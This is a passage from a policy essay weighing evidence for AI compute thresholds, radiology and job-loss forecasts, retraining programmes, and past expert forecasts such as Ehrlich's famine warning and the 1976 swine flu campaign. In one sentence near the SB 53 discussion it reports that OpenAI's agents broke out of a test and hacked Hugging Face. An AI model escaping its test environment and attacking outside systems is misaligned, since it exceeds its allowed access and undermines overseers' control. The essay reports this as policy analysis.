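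A compute threshold can also miss models made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model and then a smaller "student" that imitates it. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute. Most laws count only the student's own training, so a developer could use 10^27 FLOP to train a teacher, keep it in-house, and release a capable student that falls below every threshold. New York's first bill tried to close this gap with its clause on imitation. The EU counts the compute used to generate artificial training text, which Biden's order did not. Epoch AI also mentions reward models, which grade another model's answers during training, as a large use of compute that regulators miss.

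Google DeepMind has an interest in how governments regulate its models, so it matters that the essay doesn't recommend dropping compute. According to the essay, developers still allocate training compute in advance, auditors can check it afterwards, and officials can compare it across companies. These properties support using compute to choose which models to examine, the same limited role Heim and Koessler give it.

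### A fixed line in a moving field

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning extended trends in AI spending and in how companies divide their compute among models to estimate how many models fixed thresholds would catch. They expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. These ranges are meant to have a 90% chance of containing the right number. A threshold that instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028.

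A compute threshold set relative to the largest models keeps the regulator's workload steady, but a developer couldn't be sure whether it was covered until it knew how much compute its rivals were using. Such a threshold would also stop covering some models when larger ones were trained, which is questionable because a model that can help someone make a virus doesn't become safer when another company trains a bigger one.

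Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to follow the leading models must rise as their training compute grows, while one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability must fall as that ability takes less compute to train. The table starts both kinds of threshold at 10^25 FLOP, assuming that the largest training run grows fivefold a year and that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the slow end of the estimates Barnett cites.

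| Years after the law | Line that follows the largest run | Line that follows a fixed ability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 225 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3,375 |

Most laws leave a compute threshold fixed by default. After three years, a fixed threshold would no longer single out the leading models, because it would cover models trained with less than a hundredth of their compute. It would also miss some models that had the ability it was originally meant to catch.

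One argument for leaving older abilities unregulated is that by the time a small firm can afford models with them, hospitals, software companies and police forces may have had a few years to prepare. This assumes they will have used the time, which is another premise about impact and is more plausible for software flaws, which companies can patch, than for new viruses. California's legislature did not assume it. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further laws (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

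### The dispute over 10^25

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating advanced AI, mainly for the American federal government. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the others), publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their best models. Anthropic says its thresholds reflect its understanding of what it takes to train a dangerous model, but the section on scope contains no calculation for the 10^25 figure.

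Politico later obtained a confidential draft bill by Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a rule in the draft under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In a scheme like this, the government would use a compute threshold to choose whom to examine, and a finding about harm to determine what action it may take. Heim and Koessler recommend roughly this approach.

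In October, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that rich laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

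If the bill keeps the two-part test in the June framework, the objection is currently wrong about small firms. A startup with $50 million of revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt no matter how large its models were. But Sacks said "eventually," so his claim is a forecast, and not an absurd one. The framework adjusts its $500 million limit for inflation but not for the growth of the industry, and Kumar and Manning expect hundreds of models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Many software companies might then meet both conditions.

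Much would also depend on who counts as the developer when a company adapts somebody else's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company becomes a new provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the original compute, and a similar rule in the American bill would address much of the complaint. Fixed costs would still weigh more heavily on the smaller companies above the revenue limit. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue for a company at the limit and a negligible share for a very large one.

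Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, has said that most of the Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Claude models were among the strongest in the world that year, so if the statement is right, California's threshold of 10^26 excludes most of a leading company's models, which is a good argument against it. Outsiders can't easily check the figure, and Anthropic wants a lower threshold, but that would put its own models under stricter rules, so it has no obvious reason to understate their compute.

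McCandlish's statement weakens the case for compute thresholds in general. If Sacks is right that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, and McCandlish is right that comparable ones take less than 10^26, then models of similar ability differ more than tenfold in compute. A lower threshold would cover both, but officials could learn little from compute about which models to worry about. Kumar and Manning's projections of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP may also be too high if other companies have made the same efficiency gains.

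### Which uses the evidence supports

The trend in compute supports asking developers of very large models to notify the government, and testing those models before others. Both policies also depend on a weak value premise, that it is worth bothering some developers of harmless models to find a dangerous one early. Someone who doubts Anthropic's list of dangers could accept both policies, provided that officials revise the threshold and can also examine smaller models when they have a reason to.

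Distillation, the o1 example and the Claude models are all evidence against treating models below the threshold as safe, and a developer that wanted to avoid the rules could keep its models just below it. The EU's power to classify smaller models partly addresses this. California's expert advisers went further in November 2026, recommending baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to limit AI systems that design their own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

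To justify a particular number, researchers would have to run the same tests for dangerous abilities on models of many sizes, find the amount of compute below which no model shows those abilities, and repeat the tests as training methods improve. The results still would not show what duties developers above the threshold should have. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the state said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That threshold is based on the harm done, not on FLOP, so changing the compute threshold would not have altered the outcome. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, afterwards asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

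A ban on models above a fixed compute threshold needs the most support from outside computer science. Its advocates have to show that danger begins near the threshold, that preventing it is worth giving up every harmless model above the threshold, and that other countries will keep to the same limit.

California's Department of Technology must deliver its first review of the 10^26 figure by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend that the legislature change the figure, but the law requires it to align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If Congress accepted 10^25, the department might well have to recommend that figure, but the legislature could still keep 10^26.

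## What would justify retraining workers or steering students away from jobs?

Forecasters have told students to avoid certain careers and have urged governments to retrain workers before their jobs disappear. Unlike pauses and compute thresholds, this advice doesn't force anyone to do anything. It still needs good support, because people take years to prepare for a career and can't easily get those years back if they trusted the wrong forecast.

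### Ten years of radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said at a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. As a young radiologist recalled in The New Republic in 2024, Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outdo them within five years, but added that it "might be 10 years".

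The United States now has a shortage of radiologists, although their number rose by 12%, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, barely faster than the population (AuntMinnie, *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*). *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports average pay of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Hospitals also did the opposite of what Hinton advised, offering a record 1,208 residencies in diagnostic radiology in 2025 (Mousa, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*). In March 2026 they offered 1,478 in diagnostic and interventional radiology combined, 5% more than a year earlier (Radiology Business, *Match Day 2026*, 2026).

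Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that his 2016 remark was too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* adds that he now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together.

The economist Joshua Gans was in the room in 2016 when Geoffrey Hinton argued that AI would do the diagnostic part of radiologists' jobs and that we should stop training them. Gans found the argument compelling, but he now separates the prediction from the recommendation. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, while the recommendation also depended on what else radiologists do and how hospitals work.

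The prediction was partly right. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and newer models beat radiologists on tests for hundreds of diseases. By early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*. But models do worse in hospitals than on tests. Mousa reports that their performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from a new hospital. He also reports that most models in 2025 looked for only one finding in one type of image.

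That last limit may not hold for long. The Chinese news site Sina (2026) reported in September that *Science* had published work on a general-purpose imaging model from Alibaba. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", though AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this.

### Why better scan-reading didn't mean fewer radiologists

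It would make sense to stop training radiologists only if hospitals were going to need far fewer of them. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and checking orders.

Suppose AI took over all the interpreting and the other work still grew in step with the number of scans. A hospital could then do the same number of scans with 64 radiologists instead of 100, but it would need all 100 again if scans rose by 56%. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured patient in America rose by 60%, according to Mousa. Hospitals there switched from film to digital images in the early 2000s, which roughly halved the wait for X-ray reports, although faster scanners also contributed to the rise in scans.

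The result depends heavily on the figure of 36% for the share of time radiologists spend reading scans. One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. If reading takes up 80% of a radiologist's time, the number of scans would have to rise fivefold to keep everyone employed.

Laws and insurance also protect the job. American public health insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The FDA sets a much higher standard for software that works without a doctor, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover it, because one faulty program could harm many patients. Hinton's expertise in neural networks would not have taught him any of this. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, the radiologist John Mongan said that the people making such predictions "understood computer vision but didn't really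 understand radiology".

Gans finds radiology encouraging for other jobs because it looked especially vulnerable and has done well. Radiology's protections weaken that inference, since a company can replace its call-centre staff without a regulator's permission or a doctor's signature. Mousa gives the less comforting example of content moderation, where machines make 94% of the decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

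### Did students listen?

Surveys suggest that the forecast put some students off. In a 2018 survey of 322 Canadian medical students, one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice wouldn't consider it because of anxiety about AI (Gong, Nugent and colleagues, 2019, *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty*). Ridley's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* reports a similar share in an American survey. In a survey of 484 British students, 49% said AI made them less likely to choose radiology (Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020, *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*).

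The most recent large survey on whether AI deters medical students from radiology is weaker evidence than it looks. It asked 1,184 German, Swiss and Austrian students which factors they believed led "medical students" to avoid radiology, and 33% chose AI. *Counting coins in the dark* (Seng, Breit and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI discouraged these students themselves, but many may have been describing their classmates. Nearly twice as many chose the lack of patient contact, and only 1.7% of the students the survey could have reached replied.

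RT Medical reports that in a 2026 survey of 401 Canadian students and residents, 33% of those interested in radiology said AI discouraged them and 13% said it encouraged them. Respondents who expected AI to reduce demand for radiologists were half as likely to be interested in the field. RT Medical concludes that this belief alone can redirect careers, but students who already dislike radiology may be more willing to believe that demand will fall.

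The effect that students report in surveys is hard to find in their applications. *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, by Futela, Malhotra and colleagues, reports that applicants to American diagnostic radiology programmes rose by 9.4% between 2020 and 2025. The Association of Program Directors in Radiology reports that applicants for the 2026 intake were down 15.5% from their 2023 peak, but applications to medical residencies in general had fallen too. More importantly, there were far more applicants than places. Between 2018 and 2025, programmes never had more than 35 places unfilled, out of more than 1,000 each year. So the forecast may have changed who became a radiologist, but it can hardly have changed how many people did.

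The shortage has other causes. Imaging has grown faster than the workforce, and the share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, according to the American College of Radiology.

A radiology residency lasts four years, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists and taken no new residents from 2017, the United States would have lost the classes that finished between 2021 and 2026. At roughly 1,100 doctors a class, that is more than 6,000 radiologists, or about a sixth of the 2022 workforce. Restarting the programmes in 2026 would have produced no new radiologists until 2030. If Hinton had been entirely right, continuing to train radiologists would have left several thousand young doctors needing a new specialty. To choose between those risks, an official in 2016 would have needed a value premise about how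 much patients' waiting times mattered compared with doctors' careers.

### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

Economists call an occupation *exposed* to AI if AI could do, or help with, many of its tasks. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made the most famous estimate of this kind in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether machines could do the work of each of 70 occupations, and Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702. They classed 47% of American jobs as high risk, meaning there was a more than 70% chance that the job could be automated, perhaps within a decade or two.

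Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, estimated that machines could do 9% of jobs, about a fifth of Frey and Osborne's figure. They used surveys of what individual workers do, because people with the same job title often do different things. Neither estimate covered whether employers would automate those jobs. Frey and Osborne had said that they weren't estimating how many jobs would disappear, and American employment grew by about 20 million in the decade after their study.

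Predicting job losses from exposure to AI requires several premises about its impact. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks in a job, half of employers adopt it, and it halves the time they spend on those tasks. The labour needed for the same output falls by 12.5%. If the service becomes cheaper and customers buy 14% more of it, employers need about as many people as before. If customers buy no more, employers can still cut hours, move staff to other work or stop replacing those who retire, instead of laying people off.

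In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That is a much bolder claim than an exposure estimate, because it also depends on all the assumptions about adoption, demand and staffing needed to predict job losses. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has since argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work.

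The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI, up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Part of the 19% gap could come from faster growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that employers dismissed a fifth of their young staff.

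The comparison also doesn't prove that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widespread, according to Politis' *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds*. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study came out in 2025. On the other hand, the gap has widened steadily for a year, and a Stanford policy brief from SIEPR cites similar findings on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

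Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (November 2026), and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. Other researchers should take note of the Canadian result, because a weak market for all young workers can look like an effect of AI. Together, the findings make it fairly plausible that AI is reducing openings for beginners in some occupations. They show nothing close to the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs, though Amodei's five years run until 2030.

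### Does retraining work?

In July 2026 sixteen Nobel laureates joined economists and AI researchers in a call to prepare for AI's effects on the economy, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Governments often take "prepare" to mean "retrain". Even if Amodei's forecast came exactly true and many young people needed help, the forecast wouldn't show that training courses would help them. Showing that requires comparing people who got training with similar people who didn't.

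The largest American experiment tested the Workforce Investment Act, which funded job centres. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, 2017) randomly assigned more than 30,000 jobseekers in 28 areas to one of three levels of service. The lowest level offered basic information, the next added one-to-one help from staff, and the highest added money for training.

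Two influential studies have examined Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that offered training and extended income support to people who lost jobs to foreign competition. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) compared participants with unemployed people who had similar work histories. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used the fact that some government investigators approved more applications than others, so whether a borderline group of workers got help depended partly on which investigator handled their case. This method comes closer to a random experiment.

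*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of sector-based programmes, which train people for specific jobs in one industry, usually in partnership with employers.

| Help tested | Who was studied | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one help from job-centre staff | Jobseekers | Up by about 7% to 20% over 30 months |
| Money for training on top of that help | Jobseekers | No gain over 30 months |
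| Trade Adjustment Assistance (Schochet and colleagues) | Laid-off workers | About $3,300 lower in the fourth year |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance (Hyman) | Laid-off workers | About $50,000 higher in total over ten years |
| Sector-based training | Mostly low-paid workers | Up by about 12% to 34% after training |

The estimate of zero effect from training money needs careful interpretation because many jobseekers who were refused the money found training elsewhere, so the experiment compared more training with somewhat less. Thirty months may also be too short for the benefits of a course to appear. Still, fewer than half of the trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for, which suggests that the choice of occupation was part of the problem.

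Of the two studies of trade assistance, Hyman's has the more convincing design, because workers from a declining industry may do worse than apparently similar unemployed people for reasons that don't show up in their work histories. But Hyman measured the effect of the whole package, including income support, and the yearly gains had faded by the end of the ten years.

Sector-based programmes have the best results, but they screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, and most of their trainees previously had low-paid jobs or none. The trials therefore don't show whether such a programme would restore the salary of a 50-year-old accountant who lost their job.

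### Training for which job?

Many governments and charities spent the 2010s encouraging people to learn programming. In the 2025 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. In one of the trials that Katz and colleagues reviewed, the organisation with the largest gains trained people for IT support. AI models can now answer many of the questions that once went to support staff, so an official who copied that programme might be training people for a shrinking job.

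To recommend retraining, a forecaster has to predict what will happen in the occupation workers move into as well as the one they leave. Likewise, someone who told a student in 2016 to avoid radiology needed a view on how AI would affect the student's second choice of career.

A large programme can also leave its trainees competing with each other for the same jobs. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues varied, from town to town in France, the share of young graduates who got intensive job-search help. Those who got help found work sooner, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, especially where jobs were scarce. A trial with a few hundred trainees would miss this displacement, which would matter most if AI cut jobs in many occupations at once.

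One way to rely less on forecasts is to start from vacancies. Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones, who run training schemes in the San Francisco area, argue for this in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (2026). They estimate that the area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists, the people who operate the scanners, than a labour market of its size should have. The job pays a median of about $142,000 and doesn't require a bachelor's degree. The hospital pays the $15,000 per trainee for their 18-month course. The first group starts this year, so there are no results yet, and both of them have an interest in such courses. But an 18-month course relies on a much shorter forecast than training a radiologist, which takes about ten years.

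### Retrain early, pay compensation or wait

Retraining people before they lose their jobs is expensive even when the forecast is right, because a forecast about an occupation seldom identifies which workers will lose their jobs. Suppose forecasters correctly predict that 10% of a million office clerks will lose their jobs within five years. At $15,000 each, training all of them would cost $15 billion, or $150,000 for every clerk who needed it. Waiting and training only the 100,000 who lost their jobs would cost $1.5 billion. Early training would still be worth it if the other clerks gained from it too, or if people learn much better while they have a job. If the forecast were 50% instead of 10%, the cost for each clerk who needed it would fall to $30,000, so a better forecast makes a large difference here, unlike in many of the earlier examples.

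An official also can't tell from exposure alone who most needs help. Manning and Aguirre, whose work Brookings reviews, therefore estimate which groups and places could adapt if they lost jobs to AI. A well-paid programmer with savings may be more exposed than a secretary in a small town and still cope better.

Income support doesn't require a forecast of which jobs will disappear, because the government pays people who have already lost theirs. It protects them from hunger and debt, but it doesn't teach them anything, and some will search for work more slowly while they receive it. *Wage insurance* gives people less reason to delay, because it pays only those who take a new job at lower pay. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, it covered up to half the difference in wages, to a maximum of $10,000 over two years, for workers aged 50 or over. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak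 and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and just below the age cutoff. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the extra taxes and lower benefit payments covered the program's cost. Wage insurance would help much less if AI left few jobs of any kind.

If officials wait until jobs are lost, they can see which occupations are shrinking before they pay for courses, but the help arrives after people have lost income. Waiting is safer when job losses come slowly and courses are short. If losses came as fast as Amodei warned, colleges might not be able to expand in time, so governments could have reason to prepare courses and staff in advance without enrolling anyone.

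The young people in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data pose a problem for all three approaches. If employers are cutting openings for beginners rather than dismissing staff, many of those affected never had the job that AI took. They can't claim wage insurance on a salary they never earned, and a programme that starts with layoffs would miss them. O'Donnell and Jones suspect that AI may be "eliminating the way in" to some professions by doing the routine work on which beginners used to learn. The radiologist in *The New Republic* had the same worry, because doctors learn to read difficult scans by first reading thousands of easy ones. Sector-based programmes already place people with little experience with employers, so the evidence supports them more strongly for this group than for laid-off professionals, provided that employers still want beginners.

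## When have experts turned forecasts into bad policy?

Hospitals ignored Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, so the effects of following it were never tested. Four older forecasts were more closely tied to government policy. A biologist expected mass famine, public health officials feared a pandemic, two economists reported that growth stops once debt reaches a certain level, and a mathematician doubted that AI would get far. The people who acted on or cited these forecasts needed further premises to reach a policy, and in each case at least one of those premises was wrong or untested.

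### Famine and forced sterilisation

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, began *The Population Bomb* (1968) by saying that humanity had lost the battle to feed itself. He wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", whatever crash programmes governments started. The book had sold more than two million copies by 1971, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* over 20 times, according to The Conversation.

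The famine Ehrlich predicted required population to keep growing and food production to fall behind. He was nearly right about population. He put the doubling time at about 37 years, and the world grew from 3.5 billion people in 1968 to 7 billion in a little over 40. Raymond Ewell, one of the experts he quoted, expected India to add 200 million people by 1980, which was also close. But Ewell couldn't see how India would feed them. Another expert, Louis Bean, gave two-to-one odds that the country's grain harvest would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two to three years, but India harvested about 108 million tonnes in 1970–71.

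Ehrlich had mentioned the new varieties of wheat and rice that did much to prevent famine on the scale he forecast, but he thought it was too early to judge them. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* also credits policy and markets. Famines did kill many people in the 1970s, in Bangladesh and Ethiopia for example, but far fewer than Ehrlich had forecast, and the world's death rate fell, although he had said it was bound to rise.

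Besides contraception, Ehrlich wanted the United States to adopt taxes that discouraged births, followed "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". Under his tax plan, a couple with ten children and an income of $25,000 would have paid tax on $35,800. Some of his colleagues had suggested putting temporary sterilants in the water supply. Ehrlich thought this impossible because no suitable substance existed and society would probably fall apart first, but he wanted the government to fund research that might produce such a substance.

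For poor countries, Ehrlich adopted a proposal by the writers William and Paul Paddock to allocate food aid by *triage*, the method army doctors use to sort the wounded when they can't treat everyone. Countries judged beyond saving would get nothing, and the Paddocks thought India was probably one of them. Ehrlich also wrote that when an Indian minister suggested sterilising every man with three or more children, the United States should have pressed India to do it and sent helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors. He called this "coercion in a good cause".

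These recommendations would have been doubtful even if the forecast had been right. Ehrlich wrote that population control takes decades to work, so sterilising people in 1968 could not have prevented a famine in 1975. Triage was worse, because it would have done the most damage if the forecast was wrong. In 1966 the United States shipped nine million tons of wheat to India, a quarter of its own crop. If it had stopped because it expected Indians to starve anyway, many might have starved as a result, in a country that was a few years from growing much more of its own food.

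Ehrlich did consider that he might be wrong. His last chapter offers a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe choice because a believer loses little if there is no God. Ehrlich wrote that if he was right, the world would be saved, and if he was wrong, people would still be better fed, better housed and happier. This assumes that the remedy does no harm, in which case it is worth adopting however unlikely the danger is. The assumption is reasonable for free contraceptives, but plainly false for a man whom officials sterilise against his will or a family whose food aid stops.

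After India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency in 1975, her government increased the number of sterilisations. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) reports that there were more than 8 million in 1976 and 1977, and that officials sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation. According to Retro Report, officials also used housing as leverage and forced many people outright to be sterilised.

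Ehrlich's influence on this campaign is hard to establish. Its methods resembled those he had recommended, and millions of people had read him, including people in the countries whose food and money India depended on. Danny Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) concludes that his overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. But compulsory sterilisation had been proposed in India before the book came out, as Ehrlich's own account of the minister's suggestion shows, and President Johnson had already held back wheat in 1966 to make India adopt a stronger family planning programme. The emergency came seven years after publication. To show that the book caused part of the campaign, a historian would need evidence that Indian officials, or the foreign donors who urged them on, acted because of it. It is fair to say that Ehrlich gave coercion a scientist's approval, but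 nobody can say how many of the 8 million operations would not have happened without him.

Ehrlich never gave up his main argument. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), he and Anne Ehrlich, his wife and collaborator on the original book, called its basic message even more important than it had been forty years earlier. They have conceded that the timing of their scenarios was "way off". Admirers stress that he drew attention to environmental damage and, as Kovarik (2026) recalls in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, believed scientists had a responsibility to speak out.

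Ehrlich's warning can't be defended, as failed warnings sometimes are, by saying that it failed because people listened. He had written that nothing could prevent the famines, and plant breeders had developed the new wheat before his book appeared.

### A vaccine for everybody

The American government acted on a much more cautious forecast in 1976. Early that year, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey came down with flu, and one left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine flu virus of the type that had caused the pandemic of 1918–19, as the public health expert Harvey Fineberg told WNYC Studios. Doctors had not seen swine flu in people since the 1920s, according to Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009), so most people might have had no immunity.

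In 1976, experts were right that a swine flu pandemic could follow the next winter. Health officials recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Ford announced the programme in March. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, the army base where it was found. Vaccination began in the autumn and reached about 45 million people, a fifth of the population. The government stopped it in December because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and sometimes kill. The CDC estimates about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases. The World (2013) gives a figure of 14 deaths, and some other counts are higher.

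Less than two weeks after becoming secretary of health, education and welfare, Joseph Califano had to decide whether to release the flu vaccine that the government had withheld. He asked Fineberg and Richard Neustadt, a Harvard expert on the presidency, to find out what had gone wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) mainly criticizes officials for deciding too much at once, and does not blame them for taking the threat seriously.

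In March 1976 the US government had three decisions to make about swine flu: whether to order a vaccine, whether to prepare a vaccination campaign, and whether to inject people. Only the first two were urgent, because manufacturers needed months to produce enough doses. The government could have put off the third until autumn, when it would have known whether the virus had turned up anywhere else. Instead, officials treated all three as one decision, and the President announced it on television. After that, stopping would have looked like admitting a mistake, even though ordering the vaccine had been a reasonable precaution.

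One adviser, Russell Alexander, had suggested making the vaccine but holding it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. He thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into the body, above all into 200 million bodies. But he was mild and didn't press the point, and Neustadt and Fineberg found that other members of the advisory group barely remembered him raising it. Nobody wrote down what evidence would lead the government to change course. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the programme in 1977. Its one major recommendation, discussed in the inquiry's chapter *Reflections*, was that officials who must decide on thin evidence should set dates in advance for formally reconsidering the decision.

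A hypothetical calculation shows why such dates matter. Suppose that vaccinating everybody early would save 20,000 more lives in a pandemic than waiting for the first cases, and that side effects would kill 100 people. Early vaccination then saves lives on average if the chance of a pandemic is above 1 in 200. In March 1976, when a new virus was spreading among soldiers, a sensible adviser could easily have put the chance above that threshold. By October, the virus had not appeared for months, even during the southern hemisphere's winter, and the same adviser could have put the chance below it. The right policy could therefore have changed between spring and autumn even if nobody made a mistake in spring.

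Under Alexander's plan, stockpiled vaccine might have reached many people too late, because flu spreads quickly, vaccinating a country takes months, and each person needs about two weeks to become immune. David Sencer, who directed the CDC in 1976, later defended the programme by arguing that officials should err on the side of overreaction when lives are at stake. The programme also reached more people in ten weeks than any earlier flu campaign, and Fineberg has called the episode a "flu fire drill". But the overreaction did harm beyond the side effects. The inquiry's summary describes a progressive loss of credibility for the health authorities, who would need people's trust the next time.

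According to a report on the Fort Dix outbreak, which Neuzil (2009) quoted when a different swine flu did cause a pandemic, flu policy rests on judgments about how the virus will behave, how much harm the disease will do and whether anyone can stop it. These are a forecast, an impact premise and an effectiveness premise. In 1976 officials were unsure of all three. None was unreasonable in March, but the officials had no rule for revising them.

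### The 90% line

In May 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper called "Growth in a Time of Debt". They sorted 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009 by public debt as a share of national income, or GDP. Average growth was similar in countries with moderate and fairly high debt, but it was −0.1% a year where debt exceeded 90% of GDP. Many governments had just borrowed heavily to get through the financial crisis, and several were close to that level or past it.

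Politicians used the paper to argue for austerity (cuts in public spending and higher taxes). According to Pollin, an economist who later helped refute it, the American congressman Paul Ryan, the British chancellor George Osborne and the European commissioner Olli Rehn all cited it. The economist Paul Krugman thought it might have had more immediate influence on public debate than any earlier paper in economics.

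Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result and couldn't. His teachers assumed he had made a mistake. After about a month they accepted that he hadn't, and in April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet (World Economic Forum, *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion*, 2013). Herndon, Ash and Pollin then published corrected figures in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013).

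| Public debt as a share of GDP | Average yearly growth, original | Average yearly growth, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 30% to 60% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 60% to 90% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 2.2% |

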